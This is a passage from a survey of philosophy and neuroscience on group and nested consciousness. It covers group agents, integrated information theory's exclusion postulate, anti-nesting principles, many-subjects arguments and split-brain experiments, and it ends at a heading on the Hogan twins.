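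In the podcast interview, he explained why he gives so little weight to the feeling that a country couldn't be conscious. Our intuitions about cliff edges and party invitations have to be fairly accurate because people who misjudge them soon get into trouble, but nobody suffers for being wrong about which aliens are conscious. This is a good reason not to treat the feeling as decisive, but it applies equally to the intuition his argument depends on, that supersquids and antheads would be conscious.

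### Agents without experience

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, thinks that a company can literally want to enter a market, believe that a rival will cut its prices, and act accordingly, but he denies that such groups have any significant experience. He defines an agent as a system with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. People, dogs, robots, firms, courts and whole countries are all agents in this sense. The shoppers in a supermarket are not an agent, because nothing organises them. Nor do two people become a further agent merely by carrying a piano downstairs together.

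List thinks we should believe in group agents because they appear in some of our best theories, such as the economic theory of the firm. He also thinks groups can be aware of things. The FBI, for example, is aware of a fact if it has an explicit belief about that fact which it can use and report. He says his university sleeps during the holidays, when its offices close and only an emergency, such as a press scandal, wakes it up. These claims concern how groups function and leave open whether there is anything it is like to be one.

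Much of Schwitzgebel's evidence is evidence of agency and awareness in List's sense. Inferring experience from this evidence requires a principle that connects agency or awareness to experience. If agency were enough for consciousness, a simple robot would be conscious, and perhaps a thermostat. Requiring thoughts about one's own mental states would include some groups but might exclude many animals. Global workspace theory allows for conscious groups, but List suspects that it explains awareness and merely assumes that experience comes with it.

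He therefore turns to integrated information theory, which he admits is controversial. He uses a simplified version of phi, the theory's measure of integration. To calculate it, one divides a system into two parts, sets one part to a random state, and measures how uncertain this makes the next state of the other. One repeats this in the opposite direction and adds the two results. One does this for every possible division and finds the one where the parts depend on each other least, adjusting for their sizes. Phi is the sum for that division.

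Phi can be small even when a system exchanges a lot of information. For example, a million switches could be arranged in a ring so that each copies the switch to its left at every step. If we cut the ring into two halves, only one switch in each half copies a switch in the other. Randomising one half therefore creates one bit of uncertainty in the other, and the two directions together give a phi of two bits. A ring of two switches has the same phi, although the large ring passes on a million bits at every step. Phi for the United States could therefore be tiny even if Schwitzgebel's estimates are correct.

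List gives three reasons to expect a low phi in groups like firms and countries. They usually consist of fairly independent units. A board of directors would still function in a fairly orderly way if a random process replaced some of its members. And most information processing happens inside individual people, which is close to Chalmers's point. List concludes that such a group's phi would be far below that of a rat or a mouse.

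The argument about the board is doubtful. Phi depends on how much the other directors' states would vary, and they might think and act very differently if their colleagues behaved at random, even if the board still reached sensible decisions. The other two reasons are more convincing, because what happens next in a person's brain depends far more on the rest of that brain than on other people. But nobody has calculated phi for a country or a mouse, and the calculation may be impossible in practice for systems of that size.

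List's conclusion also depends on the theory, but only on the claim that a high phi is necessary for much experience. His argument would still hold if some systems with a high phi turned out not to be conscious. He allows that a group in science fiction might be integrated enough. The theory also rules out conscious beings inside other conscious beings, which would exclude most groups even if their phi were fairly high, but he doesn't rely on this.

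The distinction bears on what responsibilities and rights a group should have. List thinks an oil company should be held responsible for its spills because it is an agent, but should have only rights that serve individuals' interests. Schwitzgebel says he doesn't know whether a conscious country would have rights, and worries about the moral implications.

### Groups of software agents

Researchers now ask similar questions about AI systems that act together. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that several simple AI systems could unintentionally form an agent with goals that none of them has. They count a group as a collective agent if its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal.

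They tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared their errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When the median vote decided, their errors were about 89 per cent smaller than the baseline's. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, they were about 9 per cent larger. So whether the same people amount to a collective agent can depend on how they make decisions. As with List's firms, we can't infer from this whether the group has experience.

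In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) suggests that consciousness arises when many systems exchange predictions and gradually form a shared model of themselves. He plans to look for such models in simulated networks of small learning programs, but has no results yet. Even if a shared model appeared, we would need a further reason to think that the network felt anything. Fitz also speculates that awareness exists at many levels, from groups of cells to whole societies. If he is right, conscious beings are parts of larger conscious beings, which Putnam's and Tononi's rules forbid.

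## Conscious beings inside other conscious beings

Hilary Putnam was a functionalist about pain, but in 1965 he added the restriction that nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that can each feel pain separately. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees could itself feel pain. Schwitzgebel points out that Putnam gave no other argument for the restriction. Putnam didn't say why it would be absurd for a swarm to feel pain, or why bees could never evolve into a swarm that did.

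Anti-nesting principles rule out any conscious being that has other conscious beings as parts. A materialist who accepts such a principle can deny that the United States is conscious, because it has conscious citizens as parts.

Block offered a counterexample to Putnam's rule about conscious parts. Suppose that tiny conscious creatures get into Marcel's brain, and each perfectly takes over the work of one neuron or part of one. Marcel goes on drinking tea and saying how good it tastes, but according to Putnam's rule he no longer feels anything. Yet the creatures affect the rest of his brain only through the signals they pass on, so it is hard to see why their private feelings should deprive him of his. Someone who thinks experience depends on the biochemistry of neurons could say that Marcel has lost his experience because he has lost his neurons. But in that case unfeeling machines would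 have had the same effect, so the creatures' consciousness doesn't explain the loss.

The rule may even exclude ordinary people. If surgeons could keep each half of Marcel's brain alive on its own, each half might well feel pain, in which case his brain would consist of two parts that are separately capable of feeling pain. Putnam could restrict the rule to parts that already feel pain while they belong to the whole, but he would then need a reason to think that the halves of Marcel's brain don't feel pain while they are joined.

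### How integrated information theory chooses between overlapping systems

Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) has a much more precise anti-nesting principle. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from features they think every experience must have, including unity and definiteness. As an example of definiteness, when Marcel looks at his room, his experience takes in the scene in front of him, not just its left half, and not the wall behind his head. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must have matching features. It must act on itself as one thing, to a degree that phi measures, and consist of a definite set of units.

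List's simplified phi considers only a system's next state. In outline, one calculates the current version like this:

1. Choose a set of units, such as some of the neurons in a brain, and treat everything outside the set as background.
2. Find the next state that the set's present state most strongly selects, and the earlier state to which it most strongly points back.
3. Cut the set into parts by replacing signals between them with random noise, and work out how much this weakens the link to each of those two states. The smaller of the two losses counts.
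4. Do this for every possible cut, and find the one that does the least damage for the number of connections it affects. The loss at that cut is the set's phi.

For the next state, the loss is *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability of the selected state before the cut and *q* is its probability afterwards. If two switches copy each other at every step and both are on, both are certain to be on at the next step, so *p* is 1. If random noise replaces the signals in both directions, each switch has an even chance of being on, so *q* is ¼ and the loss is 2. By symmetry, the loss for the earlier state is also 2. Cutting the connection in only one direction gives a loss of 1, which is the same loss per connection, and the theory's rule for such ties is to use the larger figure. The phi of the two switches is therefore 2, as it was on List's simpler measure.

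Many overlapping sets of units can have some phi. Under the exclusion postulate, only the set with the highest phi is conscious. In an example with three units, Albantakis and colleagues calculate a phi of 0.13 for all three together, 0.17 for a certain pair and 0.04 for one member of that pair alone. The pair has the highest phi, so it is conscious, and neither the trio nor the single unit is. They justify this with the principle that "what exists is what exists the most".

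Suppose that Marcel's brain has a phi of 10 and Albertine's has a phi of 8, and that these figures stay the same however much information the two brains exchange. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores other candidates for consciousness, such as Marcel's brain plus half of Albertine's.

| Exchange between them | Marcel | Albertine | The pair | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 0 | Marcel and Albertine |
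| Conversation | 10 | 8 | 0.1 | Marcel and Albertine |
| A cable between their brains | 10 | 8 | 9 | Marcel and Albertine |
| A thicker cable | 10 | 8 | 11 | Only the pair |

Conversation gives the pair very little phi, because a cut between the two heads severs only a few connections. With the first cable, the pair has a higher phi than Albertine, but she remains conscious. Applying the theory means first finding the system with the highest phi, which is Marcel's brain, and setting it aside. This rules out the pair, since his brain is part of it, and Albertine's brain then has the highest phi of what is left. When the pair's phi rises above Marcel's, which is 10, the two people stop having experiences and a single new subject replaces them.

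Phi determines which system is conscious, but the theory measures how much consciousness that system has by a different quantity, capital Φ. This is a total over all the causes and effects that the system's parts specify within it, and over the relations among them. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) warns against confusing the two quantities. The definitions don't guarantee that the system with the highest phi would also have had the richest experience.

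### One more ballot

Schwitzgebel applies the exclusion postulate to an election. Suppose a country votes on more and more questions, and an organisation integrates the results ever more tightly. Eventually the country would integrate more information than any voter's brain, and the postulate implies that all the voters would then lose consciousness. This would happen at an exact point, because one number is either greater than another or not. Schwitzgebel finds it odd that a single postal ballot could end every voter's consciousness while their brains worked as well as before and they all still claimed to be conscious.

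IIT's defenders can reply that no ordinary election would come close. *System Integrated Information*, which defines the current version of phi, shows that phi falls when a system has fault lines, places where its parts interact weakly or only in one direction. A voter who posts a ballot and never hears back affects the system, but it doesn't affect him. Any set of units that includes him has a phi of zero, because no connection runs back to him and so a cut there changes nothing. Adding millions of voters like him doesn't raise phi. If voters follow the results on television, the system does affect them, but List's reasons for expecting a country's phi to be low still apply.

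This is a good answer to worries about real elections, but Schwitzgebel's objection only requires that some possible society be integrated enough. The 2026 paper on infinite families describes systems that satisfy all the theory's postulates and have arbitrarily large integrated information, so defenders can't appeal to a general upper limit. They also can't say that people are the wrong size to be units, because the current theory allows units of any size, from atoms to groups of neurons, and any timescale, as long as they are the ones that give the highest phi. Units of a larger conscious system must be integrated internally, but Albantakis and colleagues write that "they do not exist as complexes in their own right". A complex is a set of units with higher phi than any set that overlaps it.

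Defenders could therefore accept the consequence. They already hold that consciousness depends on how a system affects itself rather than on what it says or does, so they can expect cases in which someone's experience disappears while their behaviour stays the same. They can add that if an experience always has definite borders, there must be a point at which the borders move. This position is consistent, but it needs a good justification for the exclusion postulate, which is the only reason to think that the voters lose anything.

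Tononi originally defended it by appealing to Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than necessary, and to the absurdity of a group mind arising when two people talk. Schwitzgebel replies that the theory attributes a tiny amount of consciousness to a simple light sensor, the photodiode, so its defenders can hardly reject a group mind because it sounds absurd. He also doubts that the razor applies to wholes and parts, since a chemist who believes in a proton and an electron doesn't have to ask whether the hydrogen atom is an unnecessary assumption.

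The argument from definiteness isn't much stronger. Marcel's experience may contain exactly what it contains, but this doesn't rule out another experience that overlaps with it in the brain. A second subject, based on most of the same neurons, could have an equally definite experience. The principle that what exists is what exists the most would exclude this second subject, but Albantakis and colleagues offer it as a good explanation, not as something they can derive from experience.

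### Members who think about the group

Kammerer proposed a more restricted rule in 2015, in reply to Schwitzgebel. It applies to a whole whose organisation would normally be enough for some experience. Kammerer says that the whole lacks this experience if at least one of its parts has a job that meets two conditions:

- The part can do the job only by having conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what it is or what it should do.
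- If no part had such mental states, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the experience.

An American diplomat, for example, can't negotiate a treaty for the United States without thinking about what the United States wants. If nobody ever thought about the country, it would have no foreign policy, and much of the behaviour that makes it seem conscious would disappear. But the insects in an anthead don't know they are part of one, and the creatures in Marcel's brain can do the work of neurons without thinking about Marcel. Kammerer's rule therefore allows antheads and Marcel to be conscious. It also fits the common-sense view of a car with a driver, which seems to steer intelligently but has no mind besides the driver's.

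Schwitzgebel calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has seen, but he has three objections. One is that the principle allows for conscious groups whose members don't need to think about the group. Block's nation may be one, since each citizen only has to follow a rule about letters and numbers. The United States might be another. Schwitzgebel uses the name to mean its people and perhaps their artefacts, but others who use it may be thinking of the government or the territory. If so, they aren't thinking about the thing he says is conscious, and the principle doesn't apply to it.

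The point about the name is not a serious problem, because Kammerer could extend his rule to thoughts about anything closely related to the whole. But Schwitzgebel is right that the rule does not rule out group minds in general. His main claim is that if materialism is true, some actual or easily arranged group of people is probably conscious, and that group need not be America.

His next objection is a story about Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and processes its video from one section of the Tonga Trench, deep in the Pacific. On Monday Leo knows nothing about the group mind. On Tuesday he learns about it and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and thinks of stopping, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose sight of the trench. Leo now needs his thought about the group to do his job, so Kammerer's rule seems to imply that the group stops seeing that section,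 then sees it again on Thursday when Leo feels better. Yet Leo processes the video in the same way all week, and the group says the same things about it.

Kammerer could answer that Leo's thought was never necessary, since he did the same job on Monday without it. But hardly any thought is necessary if that means nothing could do the job without it. Kammerer's own theory allows for complicated beings that behave just like people but aren't conscious, because the smaller conscious beings who run them have to think about them. Such beings could replace the diplomats. So he needs a looser standard that still excludes Leo's thought, and wherever he sets it, someone can probably invent another Leo whose thought comes to meet the standard while the group works exactly as before.

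Schwitzgebel's last objection is that the rule is ad hoc. Kammerer supports it with a principle of simplicity, which says we should attribute consciousness to something only if we can't explain its behaviour by the mental states of other subjects. Schwitzgebel compares this to denying that baseballs break windows on the grounds that their particles do. If the principle is general, it might also rule out human minds, since one could in principle explain what people do by describing their cells. If it applies only to minds, he sees no reason to accept it. He adds that explanations at the level of the group are often simpler. For example, we can say that an army landed at a certain beach because that gave it the clearest route to the capital, while an account of every general's and private's motives would be far longer.

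Kammerer's principle is reasonable as advice about evidence. If a puppet shakes its fist, we stop thinking it is angry once we see the puppeteer, because we have lost our reason for thinking so. The principle also supports Chalmers's suspicion that a country's clever behaviour comes mostly from clever citizens. But seeing the puppeteer doesn't prevent the puppet from being angry, and a law of nature that ended a group's experience whenever Leo felt low would need a different kind of support.

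### A brain minus one neuron

So far the larger system has been a swarm, a nation or a pair of friends. But materialists who want to limit the number of conscious beings have a problem inside a single head as well. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, develops an argument whose earlier versions go back to Peter Unger and Trenton Merricks. Applied to Marcel's brain, it runs:

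1. There is exactly one conscious being where Marcel is sitting.
2. Imagine a brain in a vat that is just like Marcel's except that it lacks one neuron. A computer supplies the signals that the missing neuron would have sent. If materialism is true, this brain is conscious.
3. Marcel's head contains something exactly like it, namely all of his brain except that neuron.
4. If two things are exactly alike in themselves, either both are conscious or neither is.
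5. So if materialism is true, Marcel's brain minus one neuron is conscious, and the same goes for his brain minus any other neuron.
6. Marcel would then share his chair with billions of other subjects, so materialism is false.

Unger's version starts from the fact that Marcel's body has no exact boundary. At any moment, some skin cells are coming loose and some oxygen atoms are halfway into his blood, so many slightly different collections of particles are equally good candidates for being him. If one of them is conscious, it would be strange if the others were not.

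Clouds and trees have fuzzy edges too, and few people worry about how many trees are in the garden. One popular solution is that "tree" is vague. Every way of making it precise picks out one of the overlapping collections, so there is exactly one tree, although there is no answer to which collection it is. Segal argues in *Materialism and Mental Manyism* that this solution fails for consciousness, because "conscious" doesn't seem to be vague. A woozy person definitely has an experience, even if it is a fuzzy one. This won't convince those who accept borderline cases of consciousness, but Cutter replies that the solution requires more than borderline cases of faint experience. It may be indeterminate whether a snail has a faint experience. But when Marcel has a terrible toothache, the solution would require it to be indeterminate, for each collection, whether it is in agony or feels nothing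 at all, which is much harder to believe.

Another response is to deny that Marcel's brain minus one neuron is an object. If only ordinary objects such as brains and bodies exist, billions of candidates for consciousness are ruled out. But the halves of his brain are ordinary objects, and a half kept alive in a vat might be conscious. Some philosophers hold that only tiny particles and living organisms exist. Cutter concedes that this view would probably solve the problem, but finds it unattractive because it implies that there are no brains or tables.

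A materialist could also accept the billions of subjects. Their experiences would be almost identical, so none of them could notice the others. Cutter and Segal object that this would change what we ought to do. If we should relieve as many sufferers as possible, we should treat a large person before a small one, because a large body contains more overlapping subjects. Anyone deciding whether to go bungee jumping would also have to consider the risk to all the other subjects in their body.

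*Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, by Builes and Hare, sets out an argument against the view that a body has many conscious parts. If every collection of particles counts as a part, something made of *n* basic particles has 2ⁿ − 1 parts, so each additional particle roughly doubles the total. One author is about 20 kilos heavier than the other and has about 2 × 10²⁷ more atoms. If a similar share of the parts in each body is conscious, the heavier author contains unimaginably more subjects. The largest whale would contain nearly all the subjects on Earth, and anyone who thought of himself as a random subject should be astonished not to be part of it. Neither author accepts the argument. One thinks that finding out who you are shouldn't change your mind about metaphysics. The other points out that all the subjects in one body would be aware of exactly the same things, so they shouldn't count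 as separate possibilities.

The same point helps with the moral objection. Roelofs, as Segal reports, thinks that for moral purposes we should count beings that overlap almost completely as one. Segal thinks it obvious that we should count them strictly. Cutter asks whether it wouldn't be worse if a second person felt the very same pain. It would be worse if that person were across the room, but this is much less clear when the second subject is the same brain without one of its neurons and the same burst of activity underlies the pain of both. Cutter would say there are two bursts, since one includes a few more particles than the other, but this relies on the strict counting that Roelofs rejects.

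### Counting only the largest

Theodore Sider's solution keeps Marcel as the only subject. A house would still be a house if it lost a window, but while the window is in place, the rest of the house isn't a second house. Being a house is a maximal property, which means that large parts of a house aren't themselves houses. Sider says consciousness is maximal too. Marcel has the inner features that consciousness requires, and so does his brain minus one neuron, but only Marcel is conscious, because he isn't a large part of anything else with those features.

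Cutter calls this a "wretched subterfuge", a phrase he borrows from Kant. Suppose Marcel is in agony. His brain minus one neuron would then be, in itself, exactly like something in agony, and Sider's rule would only stop us from calling it agony. Cutter thinks such a state is just as bad as agony. The label doesn't matter for houses, because nothing is better or worse off for being a house.

The rule is also weaker than an anti-nesting principle, because it excludes only large parts. One citizen is a tiny part of a country, so the rule would allow a conscious country full of conscious citizens. It sets no threshold for what counts as large, so it's unclear whether it excludes half a brain.

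IIT's exclusion postulate solves the same problem differently. Marcel's brain and his brain minus one neuron overlap, so at most one of them can be conscious, the one with the higher phi. The election example makes this advantage of the postulate easy to miss. If IIT's defenders gave up the postulate to keep the voters conscious, every overlapping set of neurons with some phi would be conscious too.

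But they face an objection very like Cutter's. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, objects that whether a system has the most of something depends on what else exists. IIT implies that, of two physically identical systems, one could be conscious and the other not, because the second belongs to a larger system with a higher phi. Blackmon concludes that IIT has to abandon exclusion if consciousness is to depend only on the conscious thing itself. If a voter had toothache when the decisive ballot arrived, her brain would keep working just as it does in anyone with toothache, but IIT would imply that she felt nothing.

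Hedda Hassel Mørch has suggested that both ideas could be kept if having the highest phi causes consciousness, while consciousness itself is a further property that belongs to the system alone. Cutter recommends a similar view to people who think that experience is a non-physical property of animals or brains. A law of nature could produce experience only in the largest suitable thing, and the parts inside it would then really feel nothing. This answers his objection to Sider, but it isn't materialism, and it requires rather convenient laws. Cutter suggests that when collections differ by only a few atoms, chance might determine which one has experience.

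### Smaller minds in one brain

Marcel's brain minus one neuron would have almost the same experiences as Marcel. His brain might also contain many much smaller subjects, with simpler experiences that he never notices. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules assessed this idea in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities as part of a project on comparing the welfare of different species. They consider an argument with two premises. The first is that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation. The second is that there is no anti-nesting principle, so whatever would be conscious in isolation is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

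If the number of such subjects grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a human brain might contain about 400 times as many as a chicken's, because a human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million. Even someone who gave each of the two premises only a 20 per cent chance would expect about 17 times as many, because 0.2 × 0.2 × 400 is 16, and the 96 per cent chance that each brain has just one ordinary subject adds about 1. A human's pain might then matter much more than a chicken's.

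Fischer and colleagues think it very unlikely that parts of a human brain have experiences of their own. Neuroscientists who say that some kind of brain activity goes with consciousness usually mean that it occurs when people report experiences. It doesn't follow that the same activity would go with consciousness in a clump of cells that reports nothing. Functionalism doesn't support the idea either. A human brain has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but this doesn't mean that it contains 400,000 groups of neurons organised like a fly's brain. Evolution shaped a fly's brain to keep a fly alive, but it shaped each part of a human brain to contribute to what the whole person does. The extra neurons probably allow finer discrimination rather than repeating whatever produces pain thousands of times.

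This is convincing about small groups of neurons, but it doesn't affect Cutter's argument. Marcel's brain minus one neuron receives nearly the same signals as his whole brain and sends nearly the same signals to his muscles. If functional organisation is enough for consciousness, it is hard to deny that this slightly smaller system is conscious too. A functionalist therefore needs a maximality rule or a relaxed way of counting to deal with near-copies of Marcel, even if there is nothing like a fly in his head.

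Fischer and colleagues also doubt that hidden subjects would change how people should spend money to reduce suffering. If humans have them, chickens probably do too. They cite estimates that, if human and chicken welfare are valued equally, campaigns for better treatment of chickens are at least 5,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities, so a factor of 400 wouldn't reverse the order. They advise against acting on the hypothesis for now, since arguments alone are unlikely to settle it. They suggest that better evidence might come from a technology that allowed parts of a brain to report their own experiences.

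## Split brains and twins joined at the head

After surgery, the two halves of a few people's brains can respond to questions separately. The corpus callosum is a band of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres, and surgeons sometimes cut it when drugs don't control a patient's epilepsy. In some patients they have also cut smaller bands between the hemispheres. They leave the deeper parts of the brain intact, so signals can still pass between the hemispheres indirectly.

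Patients seemed so normal after the operation that Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, wondered what the callosum did. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he began with cats and monkeys. He cut the callosum and the place where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. An animal that had learned a task using one eye generally had to learn it again using the other.

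In the 1960s, Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested split-brain patients. Visual signals from the left of the point someone is looking at go to the right hemisphere, and those from the right go to the left hemisphere, which also controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. If an experimenter flashes a picture to one side, it disappears before the patient can turn his eyes towards it, so only one hemisphere receives it directly.

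Patients easily named a picture shown on the right. When it appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but could pick out the matching object with the left hand. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient called Joe, who was looking straight ahead when the word "Texas" appeared on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his remarks showed he had no idea why. Touch gives similar results. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes the psychologist Michael Miller's example of a patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. He can't say what it is, but if someone asks him to use it, he combs his hair.

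Another patient, J.W., saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. With his left hand he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. This resembles James's case of the twelve men, with two words instead of twelve. Each word affected what J.W. did, but nothing he did suggested that he had put them together.

Split-brain patients can do some things better than people with intact brains. In one experiment, they remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which other people couldn't do. In another, they found a target about twice as fast when the experimenters divided the display between the two sides, while other people gained nothing from the division. These results show that the hemispheres can work independently, but not that each has its own experience, because many unconscious processes run independently in ordinary brains too.

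### Responses across the whole field

In daily life, patients behave like one person and say they feel unchanged, although nobody has studied their behaviour outside the laboratory in much systematic detail. The hemispheres also share more than the story of the cowboy hat suggests. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, list several examples. Most patients can't compare shapes on opposite sides of a gap, but they can tell whether two tilted lines on either side of it would meet if extended. They can also tell whether two dots flashed one after the other on opposite sides look like one moving dot. Every patient tested by 2020 could say whether something had appeared anywhere in view, and where. Some patients who said they saw "nothing" in early experiments may have meant that they couldn't tell what had appeared.

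Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, studied two patients whose scans confirmed that the callosum was completely cut. Shapes and pictures appeared on either side of the midline, and the patients reported their presence, location, orientation and identity with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. As in earlier studies, they couldn't compare things across the midline. But they always knew when something had appeared, and they did well above chance on the other questions, whichever way they answered. They also did so when they were confident of their answers, and the researchers took this confidence as a sign of conscious perception. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

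De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left and at attaching words to them when they appeared on the right. If two separate agents had been answering, one would expect these advantages to depend on which hand he answered with or whether he spoke, but they didn't.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, think the hemispheres may have been exchanging hints, which they call cross-cueing. A movement of the eyes or face too small for an observer to see could be enough to convey where a picture was. Their best example is an earlier patient, L.B., who could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left. He took longer to name larger digits, and said that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

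They also point out that either hemisphere can guide either arm to point, and that pathways below the cortex carry rough information about location. Pinto and colleagues reply that their patient pointed just as quickly when he had to use the "wrong" hand, which leaves little time for hints. Volz and colleagues answer that he had many years of practice, and that Pinto's team gave no reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers.

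The two groups describe the results differently. Volz and colleagues write that a patient could report, with the "wrong" hand or aloud, where a picture was but not what it was. The 2017 study reports that patients could do both. In their letter, Volz and colleagues accept that patients gave accurate spoken answers about things on the left in five of the experiments, so their summary can't be right for all the tasks. Cross-cueing remains a plausible explanation when there are only a few possible answers, because a single hint can then identify the right one.

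A later experiment with one of the patients, D.D.C., makes the confidence ratings harder to interpret. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, he was very bad at matching pictures across the midline but felt sure he was doing well. He could combine information from the two sides only when the task forced him to work slowly, step by step. If he can be confident and wrong about whether two pictures match, his confidence isn't good evidence that he sees them together.

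### A centimetre of fibres

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested a new group of patients in Germany. They compared three people whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum with a man they call B.T. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it too, but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre at the back, in a part called the splenium. The table gives correct answers out of total attempts.

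| Task | B.T. | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers are on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | not tested |
| Show on the same hand where a touch was | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Show on the other hand where a touch was | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
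| Name an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

T.J. insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, so she tried to name only one object by touch with it. Yet she could easily use her left thumb to show where someone had touched her left fingers. When she had to copy patterns with coloured blocks, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns with her left hand.

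The researchers expected B.T. to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because the splenium mostly connects visual areas, but he showed no sign of disconnection on any task. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned patients from the same group. They found that activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but severely disrupted in those with a complete cut.

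Many of the tests were very short. N.R. named three of five objects with his left hand, only one fewer than B.T., but the researchers counted his score as no better than chance. They assumed that he had a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly, which is too high unless he knew which five objects they were using. The contrast between patients is much clearer in the tests where they had to locate touches. T.J. got only 4 out of 30 right, which is very unlikely to be bad luck.

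B.T. was also tested about six years after his operation, when his brain had had time to adapt. Other patients with only a splenium left have had trouble with some tasks within months of surgery. Time since surgery makes the comparison with the 2017 study uncertain too, because its patients had lived with the effects for many years, while the three people with a complete cut had lived with them for between six months and three years. But those three also had intact deeper pathways, so these pathways don't automatically restore communication.

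Some of the German patients have also done a version of the 2017 task while a camera tracked their eyes. Miller's abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) reports no indication of unified control, but gives no figures. In the same programme, De Haan defends the earlier findings a little more cautiously than before, now writing that cutting the callosum does not "necessarily" create two conscious agents.

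### One subject, two subjects or something in between

These experiments show which information a patient can use for which purposes. They do not settle how many conscious subjects there are in a patient, and philosophers have given several answers.

Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient contains two subjects, although she still counts the patient as one person. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

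1. People who have lost one hemisphere are conscious.
2. A split-brain patient apart from his left hemisphere is, in himself, just like someone who has lost that hemisphere. The same is true of the patient apart from his right hemisphere.
3. So each of these two overlapping systems has what it takes to be conscious.
4. The experiences based in one hemisphere don't go together with those based in the other.
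5. Experiences that don't go together belong to different subjects.
6. So there are two subjects.

The first three steps apply equally to someone whose callosum is intact, so Schechter admits that they don't establish two subjects. Two connected hemispheres may interact so closely that they support a single one. The argument therefore depends on the fourth step. The evidence for it is that patients can't compare or jointly report what appears on the two sides but, as with Sperling's letters, people may experience things together without being able to report them together.

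De Haan and colleagues also note that when ordinary people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks those on the opposite side largely independently, yet people seem to see all the objects at once. Split-brain patients may also have one experience of the whole scene and merely be unable to use its two halves together, as Pinto and colleagues believe. This view explains why patients feel unchanged, but it has trouble explaining T.J.'s denial. If a single subject felt the object in her left hand, it is odd that she sincerely denied feeling anything.

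Tim Bayne has proposed that a split-brain patient has one stream of experience that switches between the hemispheres. It comes from one hemisphere at a time, and attention or the demands of the task can quickly switch it to the other. This fits an experiment by Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry, who showed patients faces made from halves of two people's faces. Patients usually named the person on the right, but when they had to match the face to a picture, they usually chose the person on the left, whichever hand they used. On Bayne's view, changing the task changes which half they consciously see.

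His view predicts that a patient never experiences both sides at the same moment, so the patients who remembered two sequences at once are a problem for it. He could say that the stream switched between the two sides while the patterns appeared, or that one sequence stayed unconscious until the patient needed it. But the hemisphere that isn't contributing to the stream would sometimes have to do quite sophisticated work unconsciously. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could match pictures to words and related ideas without experiencing anything.

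Partial unity is a further possibility, and Susan Hurley's case of red, heat and dizziness would be an example. Suppose a patient sees a red dot on the left and a green dot on the right, and has a headache. The headache might be experienced together with the red and also together with the green, although nobody experiences the red and the green together. Painful stimulation of one hand activates areas in both hemispheres even after the operation, which gives some reason to expect pain to be shared. If unity is partial, patients should be able to compare or combine some experiences with those on either side, but not combine the two sides with each other.

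The two-subject view can explain the same behaviour, including what the patient says, if each subject has its own, similar headache. Evidence about the brain might help, since a single process below the cortex would suggest one headache and separate processes in the hemispheres would suggest two, although a single process could also produce two experiences.

De Haan and colleagues suggest testing whether each hemisphere makes its own decisions. A patient would freely choose one of four options and show his choice by imagining something, while a scanner read the activity of each hemisphere. The hemispheres' choices should often differ if there are two subjects, but match if a single subject has all the experiences. On Bayne's view, at most one hemisphere would make a conscious choice at a time. Partial unity predicts either result, depending on whether the hemispheres share the decision. Even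 different choices wouldn't be decisive, because one of them might be unconscious.

The answer could matter for other animals, such as birds, which have nothing like a corpus callosum connecting the main upper parts of their brains. Gottlieb and Fischer quote a suggestion that every bird might be a pair of cooperating subjects. But people born without a callosum often show none of the problems of split-brain patients, so its absence alone can't be enough to cause those problems.

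### The Hogan twins

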